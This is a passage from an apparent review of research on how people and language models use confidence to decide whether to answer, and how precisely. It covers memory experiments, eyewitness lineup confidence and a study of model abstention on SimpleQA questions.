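| Width of answer | Well-informed person (%) | Poorly informed person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 45 | 10 |
| 10 | 70 | 20 |
| 15 | 85 | 30 |
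| 50 | 98 | 55 |
| 100 | 99 | 75 |

The well-informed person can say "between 48 and 58", which is the narrowest answer that passes her confidence criterion and is well within the limit of 15. The poorly informed person has no answer that meets both requirements, because to be 65% sure she needs a range about 100 wide, such as "between 10 and 110", which she would be embarrassed to give. She can say "I don't know" if that is allowed. If she has to answer, Ackerman and Goldsmith expect her to sacrifice confidence and say something like "between 30 and 45", which sounds reasonable although she thinks it is probably wrong.

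They suggest that timing helps explain why people would rather be wrong than vague. A listener notices a ridiculously vague answer immediately, but may not learn until much later, if ever, that a precise answer was wrong.

To test the model, they gave 24 students 20 moderately hard and 20 very hard questions with numerical answers. The students could give a range of any width and were told to be as helpful as possible to a friend, given what they knew. They rated their confidence after each answer. They then answered the same questions with a range of fixed width, the widest that at least two of the three judges had found reasonable. At this width, they got 70% of the moderately hard questions right and 25% of the very hard ones.

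The students were 63% accurate on the moderately hard questions and 37% accurate on the very hard ones, although they could in principle have been equally accurate on both sets by choosing wider ranges on the harder one. Part of the difference came from overconfidence, which was 8 points on the moderately hard questions and 23 on the very hard ones. But the students were also less sure of their answers to the very hard questions (60% against 71%), so they weren't trying to be equally accurate on both sets.

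Ackerman and Goldsmith estimated each student's confidence criterion as the level above which answers suddenly became common. It averaged about 70%. On the very hard questions, 45% of the answers fell below the student's own criterion, compared with 27% on the moderately hard ones. A second method of estimating the criterion put more answers below it but showed the same pattern.

Two further experiments dealt with possible objections. The first tested whether students had felt free to give doubtful answers because they could attach a low confidence rating as a warning. Another group answered without giving ratings, and their ranges were about as wide and accurate. The second tested whether the very hard questions differed from the others in some way besides difficulty. Ackerman and Goldsmith used only very hard questions and had students read short texts that happened to contain half of the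 answers. Students were 57% accurate on the questions they had read about, and 25% of their answers to those questions fell below their criterion. On the other questions, they were 38% accurate and 45% of their answers fell below it. The difference therefore came from how much the students knew.

These results don't quite prove that people have a fixed confidence criterion and then break it, because someone who lowered their criterion for hard questions would give the same answers. Goldsmith and colleagues suggested in 2002 that people might adjust the criterion from question to question. Either way, the original satisficing model needs an additional constraint to stop people from giving absurdly wide ranges.

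### What happens when people can say "I don't know"

The best evidence for an informativeness criterion comes from Ackerman and Goldsmith's last experiment. Another 24 students answered the same questions but could also say "I don't know", which they did for 38% of the questions. People who cared only about passing a confidence criterion would never need this option, because they could always give a wider range.

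| | Moderately hard, had to answer | Very hard, had to answer | Moderately hard, "don't know" allowed | Very hard, "don't know" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't know" replies (%) | – | – | 30 | 45 |
| Accuracy (%) | 63 | 37 | 65 | 39 |
| Average confidence (%) | 71 | 60 | 79 | 69 |
| Below own criterion (%) | 27 | 45 | 15 | 20 |

The students mostly said "I don't know" when they had little confidence in the answer they later gave at the fixed width. Far fewer of the remaining answers fell below their confidence criterion, and the difference between the two sets of questions was now small enough to be due to chance. This fits the idea that people say "I don't know" when they have no answer that is both likely enough and precise enough. On this view, a person who says it may still know something about the answer.

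The option to say "I don't know" made the students much surer of what they reported but hardly more accurate. Quantity, which is accuracy multiplied by coverage, was about 46% on the moderately hard questions and 21% on the very hard ones, 16 or 17 points lower than for the students who had to answer everything. Accuracy was only 2 points higher, whereas in Koriat and Goldsmith's recall test the option to skip raised it by about 30 points. The two groups in this study were different students, and those who could say "I don't know" may also have given narrower ranges when they did answer. Still, the small gain in accuracy suggests that they were poor at telling which of their estimates to hold back.

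The students gave some answers that fell below their criterion even though they could have withheld them. Ackerman and Goldsmith suspect that some of these cases come from errors in estimating the criterion, but that people are also reluctant to say "I don't know" repeatedly. They suggest that this reluctance might explain why older people, and people tested after a long delay, sometimes set a lower criterion than people who remember more. If so, the older adults who reported more answers than young adults with equally poor memory may have done so because they felt they should contribute to the conversation.

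### Answers get coarser as memories fade

People usually forget details faster than the general idea. Kintsch and colleagues found that people forgot the exact wording of a text within four days but forgot its meaning more slowly. Conway, Cohen and Stanhope found that people tested up to 12 years after taking a university course had forgotten many of the specific facts but few of the general principles. So a person who wants to stay accurate could give less precise answers as time passes.

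Fisher reported an example of this in a 1996 commentary. People described a filmed robbery either soon after seeing it or 40 days later. To his surprise, the later reports contained as many statements as the early ones, and about 90% of the statements were correct at both times. But two judges rated the grain size of the statements and found that the later ones were coarser. Someone measuring only quantity and accuracy would have concluded that people had forgotten nothing in 40 days.

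*Strategic regulation of grain size in memory reporting over time* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Pansky, 2005) tested whether people can keep their accuracy steady in this way. Seventy-two students read an invented police interview about an argument in a pub and a later assault. The interview contained 22 numerical details, such as a man's weight and the size of a bill. Immediately, a day later or a week later, the students gave each detail both exactly and as a range, rated their confidence, and then chose which answer to give an investigator.

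| Delay | Exact answers correct (%) | Ranges correct (%) | Ranges chosen (%) | Accuracy of chosen answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 76 | 43 | 71 |
| One day | 30 | 58 | 61 | 49 |
| One week | 21 | 50 | 75 | 45 |

The students chose more ranges as time passed, but their accuracy still fell by 22 points in the first day. They couldn't have prevented this drop, because even if they had chosen the range every time, only 58% of their answers would have been right after a day. Their accuracy fell by only 4 more points by the end of the week, which could easily be chance, although both the exact answers and the ranges had become significantly less accurate.

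In a second experiment, 48 students could therefore choose their own ranges. A correct exact answer earned two shekels, and a correct range earned less the wider it was. A wrong answer cost one shekel on half the questions and ten on the other half. Accuracy still fell from 76% to 58% in a day, so the fixed ranges hadn't been the only problem.

The students' monitoring had got worse, and they did not compensate. In the first experiment, overconfidence rose from 12 points immediately after reading to 25 points a day later, and the gamma correlation between confidence and correctness fell from .78 to .65. An answer that felt 80% certain was now less likely to be right, so the students needed a stricter confidence criterion to stay as accurate as before. Their estimated criterion, however, was about the same at all three delays (.80, .76 and .83).

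The larger penalty in the second experiment raised the estimated confidence criterion from .60 to .73, and students gave ranges for 47% of the questions instead of 40%. Since a penalty doesn't change what someone remembers, this is evidence that they were choosing their grain size and not just reporting the most detailed memory they still had. But their accuracy did not improve, partly because the stricter criterion changed few choices. On average, fewer than three answers per student had a confidence between the two criteria. The ranges were also often too narrow to include the correct answer. For example, if someone drank four beers, a witness who changes "six" to "five to seven" is still wrong.

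Coarsening an answer (making it less precise) is harder to do well than withholding it. A person only needs to suspect that an answer is wrong to withhold it, but she also needs to know roughly how wrong it is to make it vague enough to be correct.

Studies of more realistic events partly fit this pattern. Ebbesen and Rienick found that about 90% of what people said about an event was correct whether they described it a day or four weeks later, although they recalled much less after four weeks. Flin and colleagues found that accuracy was similarly stable between one day and five months. Neither study tested people within the first day, when most of the decline in monitoring may happen. But Poole and White found that accuracy was about 95% both immediately and a week later, so it doesn't always drop on the first day. In all these studies, people could also leave details out, so it is hard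 to say how much being vague helped them stay accurate.

### Answers that aren't numbers

Researchers like numerical questions because they can measure how wide a range someone gives. Much of what people report has no numerical scale. A witness can say "reddish" instead of "red", or "dog" instead of "poodle", and Ebbesen and Rienick counted "car" as correct when the vehicle was a Corvette. Goldsmith and colleagues assumed that people choose between such answers in much the same way as they choose a numerical range, but noted that this still needed testing. Most laboratory research on memory for the general idea doesn't test this, because it uses recognition tests in which the experimenter decides how detailed the answers are. Fisher's study comes closer, since people described the robbery in their own words, but it didn't measure confidence, so it can't show how they chose those words.

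People can also be less precise by naming several possibilities. Mandelkern and his co-author give the example of someone asked who will win the Republican nomination. "Trump" is more informative, but "Trump or DeSantis" is more likely to be right. Luna, Higham and Martín-Luengo called this the plurality option and tested it in 2011 with people who had watched a slide show of a crime. For each question, people picked one of five alternatives as a single answer, then added two more to make a plural answer. They rated both answers and chose which one to report.

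People tended to report the single answer when they were confident in it and the plural answer when they were not. But the plural answers they reported were right more often than the single ones, even though people were less confident in them. People were overconfident in their single answers and underconfident in their plural ones. They apparently gave too little weight to the fact that three out of five alternatives will include the right one 60% of the time even if picked blindly. The students who estimated numbers had made much the same mistake when they underestimated how much a wide range improved their chance of being right.

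## How far can an eyewitness's confidence be trusted?

In a police interview, witnesses describe what happened, and they can leave details out or describe them vaguely. In a lineup, they look at several faces and say whether one of them is the culprit. A typical lineup contains one suspect, who may be innocent, and five or more "fillers", similar-looking people whom the police know to be innocent. A witness can't pick out a face vaguely, so the police have to judge her answer largely by how sure she is. Most of the dispute about eyewitness confidence concerns lineups.

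### From distrust to qualified trust

In the 1970s psychologists began showing people staged crimes, testing them with lineups and asking how sure they were. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was usually between 0 and .20, so confidence seemed almost useless as a guide to accuracy. The matter became urgent as DNA testing overturned wrongful convictions, 349 of them in the United States by 2016. Mistaken eyewitnesses had played a part in more than 70% of these cases. In 2005 the Supreme Court of Georgia advised judges to stop telling jurors that they could consider a witness's certainty, and New Jersey now instructs juries that confidence is generally unreliable.

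The first revision came in 1995, when Sporer and colleagues pooled 30 experiments. Among people who had picked someone from the lineup, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was .41. This is the correlation that matters in court, because only people who had picked someone would testify against a defendant. Later authors still often cited the analysis as evidence that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

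Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argued that when police run a first lineup properly and record the witness's confidence immediately, a highly confident identification of the suspect is very likely to be right. They still thought courts should ignore confidence expressed later, including at trial. Wells was an unlikely defender of confident witnesses, since he had co-written one of the 1978 studies that cast doubt on confidence as a guide to accuracy and had spent decades trying to reform police lineups.

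### Why the correlation misled people

A correlation measures how closely confidence and correctness go together across a group of witnesses. A juror, however, wants to know how often witnesses who are 95% sure are right. To find out, researchers sort identifications by confidence and calculate the share that are correct at each level.

In 1996 Juslin, Olsson and Winman pointed out that the correlation between confidence and correctness can be low even when witnesses are perfectly calibrated. It then equals the standard deviation of confidence divided by the standard deviation of correctness (scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong). Suppose 50 witnesses are 60% sure and 60% of them are right, while another 50 are 80% sure and 80% of them are right. The two standard deviations are .10 and .46, so the correlation is only .22. If 50 witnesses were 40% sure and 50 were 100% sure, also with perfect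 calibration, the correlation would be .65. In both groups of 100, 70 witnesses are right, and a juror could take each witness's confidence at face value. The correlation is lower in the first group only because its members differ less in how sure they are.

Real data show the same thing. In an experiment by Brewer and Wells, the correlations between confidence and accuracy were .32 and .36 for the two people witnesses had to identify. Yet witnesses who were at least 90% sure were right 85% of the time, compared with 27% for those at most 20% sure.

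### Which mistakes count?

Picking a filler counts as an error in that 85%, as it is for the witness. But the police know the fillers are innocent, so they don't charge a filler whom a witness picks. A court sees only witnesses who picked the suspect. Wixted and Wells therefore left out filler picks and calculated what share of suspect identifications were correct at each level of confidence. Researchers call the result a confidence-accuracy characteristic curve.

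Leaving filler picks out of the calculation makes a large difference to measured accuracy. Suppose that witnesses make 100 confident picks from six-person lineups. They pick the culprit 85 times, and the other 15 picks come from lineups that don't contain him. If an innocent suspect is no more likely to be picked than any of the fillers, he will receive on average one sixth of those 15 picks, or 2.5. The witnesses then identify 87.5 suspects, of whom 85, or 97%, are guilty. The same witnesses' accuracy rises from 85% to 97% because the 12.5 filler picks are no longer counted.

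Wixted and Wells averaged the results of 15 experiments that had used the same confidence scale. Suspect identifications were right 97% of the time when witnesses were 90–100% sure and 64% of the time when they were 0–20% sure. Half of the lineups in most such experiments contain the culprit, so suspect identifications made by guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Wixted and Wells also obtained the original data from three of the experiments that Sporer and colleagues had pooled. The correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged .37 in the three, but suspect identifications were right 97% of the time at the highest level of confidence and 61% at the lowest. Some of the evidence that had persuaded courts to disregard confidence therefore supported considering it when researchers measured what jurors need to know, which is how often witnesses at a given level of confidence are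 right.

### How often is the culprit in the lineup?

The 97% also depends on how many lineups contain the culprit. If the police never put him in a lineup, every identification of a suspect would be wrong, however sure the witness was.

Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, reanalyzed a large experiment by Ayala and colleagues. When witnesses saw all the faces at once and the culprit was among them, 414 of 1,390 (29.8%) picked him with at least 90% confidence. When he was absent, 52 of 1,383 picked someone with the same confidence. One sixth of those picks, about nine, would fall on an innocent suspect, or 0.65% of the lineups without the culprit.

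Now suppose that the police run 1,000 lineups and that 500 contain the culprit. Witnesses will confidently identify about 149 guilty suspects and three innocent ones, so 98% of these identifications are right. If only 100 of the lineups contain the culprit, witnesses will confidently identify about 30 guilty suspects and six innocent ones, and 84% are right. In general, if b is the share of lineups that contain the culprit, and g and i are the rates at which witnesses identify guilty and innocent suspects, then

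share correct = b × g / [b × g + (1 − b) × i].

The table applies this formula to the same experiment. "Low confidence" means 60% or less.

| Lineups that contain the culprit (%) | High-confidence identifications correct (%) | Low-confidence identifications correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98 | 80 |
| 35 | 96 | 68 |
| 25 | 94 | 57 |
| 10 | 84 | 31 |

High-confidence identifications remain much more accurate, but no level of confidence has a fixed accuracy. The table is also based on the assumption that witnesses behave the same way however often the culprit is present.

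In most places, nobody knows the true share of lineups in which the suspect is guilty. In a national survey, more than a third of US investigators believed that they needed no evidence against someone before putting him in a lineup. Behrman and Richards examined 306 lineups in Northern California in which a witness had picked someone. In 40% of them the police had no earlier evidence against the suspect, and in another 30% they had very little.

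A field study in Houston in 2013 covered 348 lineups in robbery cases, and Wixted and colleagues estimated that 35% of them contained the culprit. Witnesses who are only guessing should pick the suspect about as often as any one filler, so a surplus of suspect picks points to guilty suspects. Wixted and colleagues then used a signal-detection model to estimate how many more culprits had been in the lineups without being identified. To test the method, Wixted and Mickes applied it to the data from Ayala and colleagues without using the record of which lineups contained the culprit. The estimates were 45% where the true share was 50%, and 60% where it was 61%. This is good evidence that the method works for fair lineups, though the Houston figure comes from one police department.

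The share of identified suspects who are guilty changes again before trial. Wixted and Wells imagine 10,000 highly confident identifications, of which 2% are wrong. If all 200 innocent suspects insist on a trial and 97% of the 9,800 guilty ones plead guilty, the courts will try 200 innocent people and 294 guilty ones. Judged by the identification alone, a defendant would then have a 40% chance of being innocent. Wixted and Wells also tried other assumptions, under which 96% of the confident identifications at trial would be right. An expert who tells a jury that such witnesses are right 97% of the time may therefore mislead them badly, even if the figure is correct for lineups.

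### What the police have to do

Wixted and Wells limit their claim to what they call pristine conditions. There are five:

1. The lineup contains only one suspect.
2. The suspect doesn't stand out.
3. The police warn the witness that the culprit may not be there.
4. The officer running the lineup doesn't know who the suspect is.
5. The officer records the witness's confidence as soon as she makes her choice.

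For confidence to be trusted, the witness must also not have tried to identify the suspect before. Lin, Strube and Roediger (2019), in *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification*, explain that if the police show a witness photographs and later a live lineup, and only the suspect appears in both, he may look familiar because she saw his photograph. Witnesses also tend to stick to their first choice even when it was wrong.

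Lineup fairness has the clearest effect on the accuracy of confident identifications. In an experiment by Wetmore and colleagues, witnesses who gave the highest confidence rating were always right when they identified the suspect from a fair lineup, but only 80% of the time when the lineup was biased against him. Colloff, Wade and Strange tested 8,925 people on lineups for culprits with a distinctive feature, such as a black eye. About 66% of high-confidence identifications were right when only the suspect in the lineup had the feature, compared with about 86% when everyone had it or the experimenters covered it up. Even 86% is well below the usual 95% or more, and Wixted and Wells could find no obvious reason for the difference.

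Police can make a lineup unfair without meaning to. Michael McAlister became a suspect in a sexual assault because he resembled a sketch made with the victim's help. He spent 29 years in prison for the crime, which was committed by another man who looked strikingly like him. An innocent man found this way will probably resemble the culprit, so fillers who merely fit a description such as "white, mid-20s, short dark hair" give him little protection. Wixted and Wells recommend choosing fillers who also resemble the sketch. The same problem arises when police find a suspect from security-camera pictures.

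A witness who is unsure has a substantial chance of being wrong even at a properly run lineup, and a badly run lineup raises that chance.

### What feedback does to confidence

In 1984 the police showed Jennifer Thompson a set of photographs after she was raped. She hesitated for nearly five minutes and then said she thought one of the men, Ronald Cotton, was "the guy". The police encouraged her, and she became more confident. She identified him confidently at his trial in 1985, and he spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000 she wrote in the *New York Times* that she had been completely sure when she first picked out his photograph.

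Wells and Bradfield showed in 1998 that a remark such as "Good, you identified the suspect" made witnesses much more confident in a mistaken identification they had just made. In 2014 Steblay, Wells and Douglass combined the experiments on such feedback and found that it raised confidence in mistaken identifications by about one standard deviation. If confidence follows a normal curve, that would lift an average mistaken witness above 84% of mistaken witnesses who had received no feedback.

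The experimenters had asked witnesses to recall how sure they were when they made their choice, before the feedback. A court therefore can't make up for a missing record of a witness's original confidence by asking the witness to think back. Feedback also made witnesses report that they had seen the culprit better and paid more attention. Most witnesses in Wells and Bradfield's study denied that the feedback had influenced them, but it affected them as much as it affected those who admitted its influence.

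Accurate witnesses gain less confidence from feedback than mistaken ones do, so feedback also weakens resolution. We would expect this if people infer their confidence from whatever cues they have. An officer's approval is a strong cue, but it depends on whom the police suspect, not on what the witness remembers.

Officers may give feedback without knowing it. Garrioch and Brimacombe led some of the people running their lineups to believe that the culprit was in a certain position, although he was never there. Witnesses who picked the person in that position were much more confident than witnesses whose lineup was run by someone with no such belief. Everyone running the lineups denied giving any feedback, and 95% of the witnesses said they had received none. An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect can't make this mistake, as long as he records the witness's confidence before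 anyone else speaks to her.

### Can a court apply the average to one witness?

Sauer, Palmer and Brewer (2019), in *Pitfalls in using eyewitness confidence to diagnose the accuracy*, accept that highly confident identifications are very accurate on average. They object that a court has to judge a single identification and often can't know whether the lineup was fair.

One possible reply is to test whether the lineup is fair. The researchers in Houston gave the witness's description of the culprit to people who had not seen the crime and asked them to guess which person in the lineup was the suspect. For 30 randomly chosen lineups, they guessed correctly 18% of the time, close to the 17% expected by chance. But the test detects only whether the suspect fits the description better than the fillers do. A suspect who fits it no better may still look more like the culprit. Another group of Houston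 lineups failed the test, even though the police had presumably tried to make them fair.

A rough calculation shows how much the accuracy of confident identifications depends on a fair lineup. The Houston witnesses made 72 highly confident identifications of suspects and 17 of fillers. With five fillers in each lineup, Wixted and Wells estimate that about three of the 72 suspects were innocent (17 divided by 5), so 96% of the suspect identifications were right. If innocent suspects had been three times as likely to be picked as the average filler, about ten of the 72 would have been innocent, and the figure would drop to 86%.

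Wixted and Mickes looked for such a bias by allowing innocent suspects in their model to be more familiar than fillers to witnesses. This didn't improve the fit to the Houston data, and assuming even a small bias made it worse. The result is evidence against a large bias across the city's lineups. But it doesn't show that any particular lineup was fair, so Sauer and colleagues' objection still applies to individual cases.

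A poor view of the culprit raises a similar difficulty. Ayala and colleagues simulated viewing distances from 10 to 210 feet. Witnesses made more than 400 high-confidence identifications of suspects at 10 feet but only 33 at 210 feet, of which 89% were right. At 210 feet, witnesses apparently and sensibly required a stronger feeling of recognition before they reported high confidence. In a harder task used by Lockamyeir and colleagues, only 19 of 1,194 people confidently identified a suspect at 20 meters, and 63% of those 19 were right.

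Wixted and Mickes stress how rare these identifications were. Rarity limits the number of mistakes, but it doesn't help a defendant whom one of those 19 witnesses has picked out. With so few cases, the 63% figure is also very uncertain. A court can reasonably conclude that high confidence after a very poor view deserves less trust than the usual figures suggest, but nobody can yet say how much less.

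### What the wrongful convictions can tell us

In *Convicting with confidence?*, Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020) object to how supporters of using confidence to judge identifications have used the DNA exoneration cases. Wixted and Wells had written that witnesses had low confidence when they first identified most of the misidentified exonerees. Wixted also told a New York jury in 2019 that confidence at the first test was the most important factor in judging an identification.

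Garrett, a law professor, studied the first 250 DNA exonerations and obtained trial records for 161 of the cases that involved mistaken eyewitnesses. In 34 of the 161 (21%), a witness testified to having been unsure at first. In 64, a witness had at first picked someone else or nobody, and in 15, a witness had claimed never to have seen the culprit's face. Some cases had more than one of these problems, and 91 (57%) had at least one. For the other 70, nobody knows how sure the witnesses were at the start. The trial records are a weak source because they mostly contain witnesses' later memories of how confident they had been, which feedback can distort.

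*In the DNA Exoneration Cases, Eyewitness Memory Was Not the Problem* (Wixted, Mickes and Fisher, 2018) had already answered similar criticism. It argued that even these cases show how reliable a first test can be, and that a badly run test doesn't automatically make a witness's memory unreliable. *Doing right by the eyewitness evidence* (2022) replied briefly to Berkowitz and colleagues, and Garrett, Berkowitz and Loftus (2022) responded in *Eyewitness Confidence May Not Be Ready for the Courts*.

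Berkowitz and colleagues are right about the records. The 91 cases show that early signs of doubt were common and that courts convicted people despite them. But the records of the other 70 cases don't mention early doubt, which is not evidence that those witnesses were unsure. Exonerations also can't show how often confident witnesses are wrong, because they leave out all the confident witnesses who were right.

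Berkowitz and colleagues also point out that a witness's memory may be contaminated before the first lineup. She might see the suspect's photograph in a newspaper or on Facebook, and then recognize him from the photograph. In 321 (46%) of the 703 exonerations in a national registry that involved mistaken eyewitnesses, the police initially suspected someone because of what an eyewitness had told them. For instance, a victim might have seen a man in the street and mistaken him for her attacker. Such a witness has already made her identification before the lineup, and an officer can't undo it by following all five rules. This seems to be the most serious practical limit on the claim, because the lineup may still look fair.

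Confidence is also a less reliable guide to accuracy in some groups of witnesses. Children tend to be overconfident in mistaken identifications, and Berkowitz and colleagues cite evidence that confidence is less useful in people aged 40 or over. In one study, people who were poor at recognizing faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were completely sure.

According to *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* (2025), studies since 2017 have had mixed results on whether Wixted and Wells's claim holds for adults. Mickes, Amendola and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups*, found that confidence is somewhat informative about accuracy even without a lineup. In a showup, the police present a single suspect soon after the crime, so there are no fillers for a mistaken witness to pick instead. In a laboratory experiment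 with 229 people and live showups, identifications that were both fast and highly confident were more likely to be correct.

Researchers who disagree about how far to trust confidence mostly agree on how to collect it. *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship* (2025) advises the police to prefer lineups to showups, to ask for confidence immediately, and to record the procedure on video so that others can see how long the witness took. Several US states already require that the officers who run lineups not know who the suspect is. A video would also show how sure the witness was before anyone told her she was right, which is not known in the DNA cases.

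### Letting witnesses say "I'm not sure"

A witness at a lineup usually has to pick someone or say that the culprit isn't there. If she rejects the lineup, she may be sure that none of the faces is his, or she may have no idea. This may be one reason confidence is a much weaker guide to accuracy when witnesses reject a lineup than when they pick someone. Adding "not sure" as an answer would separate the witnesses who are sure from those who have no idea, and turn the lineup into a form of free report. An article in The Jury Expert compares the option to a quiz in which a right answer wins $10,000 and a wrong one loses the same amount, where most people would rather not answer a difficult question.

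We can use the data from Ayala and colleagues to estimate roughly what might be lost if everyone who picked a face with low confidence had said "not sure" instead, or if only the most confident witnesses had picked anyone.

| Witnesses who still pick someone | Suspect identifications correct (%) | Culprits identified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All who did so | 90 | 64 |
| Medium or high confidence | 96 | 46 |
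| High confidence only | 98 | 30 |

These figures are for lineups that show all the faces together, with the culprit present in half of the lineups. Dropping the low-confidence picks would raise accuracy by 5 percentage points and lose 19 of every 100 culprits. Dropping the medium-confidence picks as well would add only 2 points and lose another 16 culprits. Innocent suspects are identified in about 7% of lineups without the culprit. Dropping the low-confidence picks would reduce that to 2%, and dropping the medium-confidence picks too would reduce it to under 1%.

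Real witnesses might not use the "don't know" option so neatly. Weber and Perfect tested it in 2012 and found that people who could say "don't know" made more accurate decisions when they did decide. But the police can get much the same benefit by letting everyone choose and recording how sure they are. A hesitant identification may still be a useful lead, as long as nobody later presents it to a jury as a certain one. The case for offering "not sure" is stronger when witnesses feel they must pick someone, because a witness who says she isn't sure has no mistaken choice to become committed to.

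### Describing an event in an interview

Gronlund and Benjamin (2018) point out that a witness's choices about how to answer an interviewer's questions indicate how much she knows. She can give a vague answer or a precise one, say that she doesn't know, or answer quickly or with hesitation. An interviewer who demands a definite answer to every question loses this information and makes the witness less accurate.

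Suppose an interviewer asks a witness 20 questions. She knows eight answers exactly and six roughly (for example, that a man was between 30 and 40), and has no idea about the other six. If she has to answer every question exactly, she might guess one of the remaining 12 correctly, making her accuracy and quantity both 45%. If she may say "I don't know" but must otherwise be exact, she gives eight answers, all correct, for an accuracy of 100% and a quantity of 40%. If she may also answer roughly, she gives 14 correct answers and her quantity rises to 70%, although six of the answers are less informative. Permission to say "I don't know" therefore works best when she may also answer roughly.

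Unlike this witness, real witnesses don't judge their own memory perfectly. In 2008, Weber and Brewer tested how people manage by asking them about a crime they had watched. As in the experiments with general-knowledge questions, coarse answers were right much more often than precise ones, and people tended to give the precise answer when they were confident in it.

Evans and Fisher (2011) compared ways of interviewing people about a crime, either soon after they had seen it or later. People who could choose what to report, and how precisely, largely stayed accurate after the delay by giving less information and less precise answers. A witness whose account has become vaguer may therefore have stopped claiming to know details she has forgotten, though a defense lawyer might take the vagueness as a sign that she has become unreliable. The police still have a reason to interview witnesses early,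 because a late account can be just as accurate but lack the detail they need.

Sauer and Hope (2016) had some participants do a second task while watching an event, so that they would learn the details less well. These participants' precise answers were less accurate than those of people who had watched with full attention, but their coarse answers were not. They could have protected their accuracy by being vaguer, but they still gave up some of it to be informative. Their confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as that of people who had paid full attention.

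In a second experiment, Sauer and Hope compared two ways of collecting answers. Some people answered each question once, at whatever level of detail they liked, as witnesses normally do. Others gave both a precise and a coarse answer and then chose between them, as in most laboratory research on grain size. The second group chose more cautiously, and their confidence was a poorer guide to accuracy. Laboratory studies that use the two-step method may therefore overstate how cautious witnesses are in a real interview and understate how useful their confidence is.

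## Do language models use confidence to decide whether to answer?

When a language model may reply "I don't know", it takes a free-report test, and researchers can score it as Koriat and Goldsmith scored their students. Papers on language models use other names for the scores:

| Usual name in papers on language models | Name in memory research | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Quantity | Right answers ÷ all questions |
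| Selective accuracy or answered accuracy | Accuracy | Right answers ÷ answers given |
| Coverage | Coverage | Answers given ÷ all questions |

### Two kinds of confidence

Researchers measure a person's confidence by asking her to write down a number. With a language model, they can also use the probabilities it computes as it answers. A model writes text in short pieces called tokens, and before writing each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. If it answers a multiple-choice question with a single digit, the probability of that digit is one measure of its confidence.

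These raw probabilities are often much too high. Researchers correct them by raising each option's probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results so they add up to 1. They choose the τ that gives the best calibration on a separate set of questions. For GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, the best τ in one experiment was 4.1. If GPT-4o gave one option 97% and the other three 1% each, its corrected confidence would be about 50%.

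The other method is to ask the model how sure it is. Users can see this stated confidence, and researchers can collect it even when a company does not release the probabilities. The two measures often differ.

### Forced and free answers from four models

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, ran four experiments with the same 1,000 factual questions. They took the questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark that is hard for language models, and had another model write three wrong options for each. The options for "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" included another engineer, the chemist Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate".

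In the first experiment, the models had to choose one of the four options. In the second, they could also abstain by choosing a fifth option. The table compares the results with those from Koriat and Goldsmith's 1996 multiple-choice test. The students' free-report scores are for the group with the moderate penalty.

| | Forced report: correct (%) | Free report: coverage (%) | Free report: quantity (%) | Free report: accuracy (%) |
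|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7 | 43.4 | 30.0 | 69.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1 | 72.8 | 41.6 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7 | 18.0 | 13.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8 | 56.2 | 40.1 | 71.4 |
| Students, 1996 | 63.5 | 56 | 47.3 | 84.4 |

The figures in the table come from the paper's counts of right, wrong and withheld answers. The paper instead reports an accuracy of 60.5% for Gemma and 73.1% for Qwen, and a coverage of 83% for DeepSeek.

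The models tended to abstain when their confidence was low. For GPT-4o, each 10-point rise in corrected confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Kumaran and colleagues tested other possible explanations by measuring how hard each question was (from 20 further runs of GPT-4o), how closely Wikipedia summaries matched it, and its wording and topic. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any of these. But confidence left most of the variation in abstaining unexplained.

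The models also seemed to require different levels of confidence before answering. Gemma abstained half the time when its confidence was about 38%, Qwen at about 68% and DeepSeek at about 74%. The paper gives 77% for GPT-4o, although its simplest regression, which uses confidence alone, implies 56%. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of the questions. The experimenters left it out of the analysis, so the results describe only models that abstained more often.

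### How the models compare with people

GPT-4o and the students got almost the same share of questions right when they had to answer every question. When they could abstain, the students' accuracy rose by 21 points and their quantity fell by 16, while GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 5 points and its quantity fell by 34.

If we assume that no answers changed between the two tests, we can work out what share of right and wrong answers the students and models withheld. The students withheld 76% of their wrong answers and 26% of their right ones, a difference of 50 percentage points. GPT-4o withheld 63% of its wrong answers and 53% of its right ones, a difference of 10 points. The difference was 14 points for Qwen, 7 for DeepSeek and 6 for Gemma.

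About 60% of the answers that GPT-4o withheld would have been right. If a right answer gained a point and a wrong one lost a point, abstaining would have lowered its score from 27 to 17 points per 100 questions. Under the same scoring, abstaining raised the students' score from 27 to 39. It would have raised GPT-4o's score only if each wrong answer lost more than about 1.5 points.

This comparison has several limits. The models answered different questions, with four options instead of five, so a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right rather than 20%. Koriat and Goldsmith made their wrong options as plausible as they could, whereas some of the models' options were absurd. The students' forced-report score also includes the group that later faced the high penalty, which knew somewhat more.

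The difference in instructions matters more. The students knew the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. The models had no payoffs, and their prompt included the advice that "it's better to be safe than sorry" and a false warning that some questions might have no correct option. A model might therefore have chosen the fifth option because it judged all four answers to be wrong, rather than because it was unsure which one was right. These two judgments could lead a model to withhold different answers.

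The models' answers were also less stable than the students', which hardly changed from one test to the other. For 18% of the questions, the option GPT-4o had chosen in forced report was no longer the most probable of the four. GPT-4o's decisions are therefore only roughly comparable with those of the students, who chose between giving their earlier answer and giving none, and the figures for withheld answers are estimates.

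### Was monitoring or control to blame?

A small gain in accuracy can come from poor monitoring or from poor control. The type-2 area can help tell these apart, because it measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

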